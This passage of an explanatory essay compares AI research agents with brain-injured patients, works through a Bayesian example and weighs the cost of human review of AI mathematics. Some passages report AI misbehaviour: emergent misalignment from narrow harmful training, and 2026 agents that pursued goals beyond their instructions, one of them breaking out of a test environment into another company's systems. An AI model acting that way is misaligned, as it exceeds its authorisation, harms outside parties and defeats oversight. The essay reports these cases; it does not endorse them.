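Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into one belief. The agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable, which counts against a general lack of ideas. But when those hypotheses failed, the agents needed new ones and seem to have had few.

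Patel asked Sutskever what makes someone good at choosing research directions. Sutskever said he looks for beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. When an idea has all of these, he believes in it enough to keep going when experiments contradict it. Without that belief, he said, he could not tell whether the idea was wrong or the program testing it had a bug.

Simple arithmetic can do part of what seems to require feeling here. Suppose an agent gives its best hypothesis a 40% chance of being true. It runs a small experiment that would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and would report an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The experiment detects no effect. Across all cases, the hypothesis would be true and the experiment would detect nothing 28% of the time (70% of 40%), while the hypothesis would be false and the experiment would detect nothing 57%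 of the time (95% of 60%). The chance that the hypothesis is true is therefore now 28/85, or about 33%.

A drop from 40% to 33% is no reason to give up an ambitious idea. An agent that made this calculation would run a larger experiment if the idea was valuable enough, and Kirgis's agents had money left to do so. The calculation doesn't require a sense of beauty, but it does require the original 40% estimate, and scientists often can't explain where such estimates come from. Sutskever's sense of beauty might be one source, and a model trained on the outcomes of many research projects might be another.

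Choosing the question is harder to reduce to calculation, and there is little evidence about it. Even if OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, Buzzard's reaction suggests that many of the results in his field didn't matter much to him. Other results address problems that mathematicians have cared about for decades, but people had already decided that those problems mattered.

### The likeness to patients

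Kirgis's agents resemble some of the patients. They succeeded at the well-defined parts of the work but did badly when they had to organise it themselves, like the patients Shallice and Burgess sent on errands. They knew that reviewers had rejected their papers but didn't change direction, much as some ventromedial patients identified the bad decks but kept drawing from them. They also made reasonable observations but didn't finish the argument they built on them, like the architect who could analyse a room but not redesign it.

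The analogy is weaker in its details. Elliot could spend an afternoon choosing between two ways to sort documents, while the agents made major decisions within hours and then had time left over. More importantly, the patients lost an ability they once had, whereas nobody damaged the agents and there is no healthy version of them for comparison.

Training may explain the agents' failures without reference to emotion. Sutskever compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks AI models resemble the first. A system with so much practice at problems that someone else has set and graded could easily do well on tests but badly at open-ended research.

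A company that gives a model a mathematics problem chooses the task and defines success, as an examiner does for a patient, so both can miss weaknesses that appear only in unguided work. But those weaknesses can differ between patients and models, so similar test results are poor evidence of a shared cause.

Researchers could test the comparison with patients further by interrupting an agent after ten hours and telling it only to start again with a different approach. If its papers became much better, the agent would resemble a patient who has the ability but needs a prompt to use it. If not, it probably lacks the ideas or the judgement. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra day, which the persona agent used to try a new method. The method failed and the paper was still bad, but one day may have been too short for a fresh start.

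### Changing or removing a character

At least in principle, a system can have good judgement without a character. Developers train many language models to be polite and helpful assistants, but this training has no obvious connection to finding proofs.

Google's co-mathematician is modest evidence that research doesn't depend on one stable character. Copies of the same underlying models act as coordinator, programmer and critic, and together they solve more problems than one model does alone. They also have better tools and more computing power than the single model, so the division into roles may explain only part of the improvement.

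Studies of personas show that changing a model's character can change its behaviour in unexpected ways. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The persona agent in Kirgis's study found that training a model only on the style of such answers, without the harmful content, did not have this effect. If so, a model's manner of speaking can be separate from its tendency to do harm. But this result comes from one of the two rejected papers. The author who graded it thought the traits looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer said that one of the main findings was close to true by definition.

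Some traits may matter to how a model works. The caution that Claude Mythos Preview showed when researchers steered it towards "perfectionist" might help it check a proof but make it worse at bold guesses. One of the original authors complained that the persona agent's paper was so heavily hedged that he couldn't tell what it had done. A trained habit of caution could have contributed, but nobody tested that.

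None of this shows how removing a character would affect a model's ability to do research. A direct test would train several versions of one model and give them the same research questions. One version would have the usual assistant character, one would have a different character, and one would write only impersonal reasoning. A fourth would get the same amount of extra training on unrelated text, because any additional training can damage existing abilities. If the impersonal version did as well as the others on problems with clear answers but worse on open-ended ones, that would suggest that having a character helps with open-ended research.

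Removing the character wouldn't necessarily stop the system from pursuing goals. In 2026, agents trained for long tasks pursued goals beyond their instructions, and ETV Bharat reports that one case involved breaking out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

### What it costs to keep people involved

Choosing the main question takes people little time. A metallurgist can decide in an afternoon what a machine should investigate for a month. She may choose badly, or overlook a question that a machine would have found, but she won't delay the work much.

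Judging and checking results is much slower than producing them. If an expert needed a week to understand and assess each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results, one person would need about eight working years to get through them all. At three hours each, the machine could produce 372 results one after another in about 47 days, and it can work on many at once. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, said that just reading the list of summaries, which runs to about 40 pages, was overwhelming.

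Bad writing adds to the delay. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. He said he would have binned it if he had received it as a journal editor.

People also have to be available during the work. Google's system prompts users for help when it gets stuck, so its work may pause until they reply. The exchange can also save time. Semon Rezchikov, another user, said the system helped him recognise a dead end that could easily have taken him a week.

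These delays give companies a reason to automate more tasks, and competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI says it put its model to work on the Millennium problems, seven famous questions each with a $1 million prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A company in such a race may not want to wait for a mathematician to choose the next step.

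The pressure is probably greatest in AI research, where a faster machine can help build its successor. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI claimed GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this contribution. Such omissions make these claims hard to assess, but the claims do show what companies think customers and investors want to hear.

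The mathematician Terence Tao is more hopeful in an interview quoted by Willison (2026). He expects large collaborations in which people do the creative parts of a problem and machines do most of the technical work. Lackenby's proof fits this only partly, because the machine also supplied the clever strategy. Machines may take over producing ideas sooner than they take over deciding which ideas matter.

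Mathematicians who work through a problem may also discover a technique or another question along the way, which is a reason to keep people involved even when it slows the work. Nobody learns from an unread proof, but OpenAI's results can still lead to new mathematics. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a disproof one of the company's models found in May had already inspired further results by August.

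But people can decline to do the work. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising how OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result, and the Association for Human Mathematics has asked colleagues to stop collaborating with the company. If enough experts refuse to check a laboratory's results, the laboratory will have to slow down or rely on machines to check them.

OpenAI has accepted a delay in at least one case. On 26 October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically sound enough to "exist". The proof is 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists is withholding it until they are convinced it is correct, so nobody outside the committee can check it yet.
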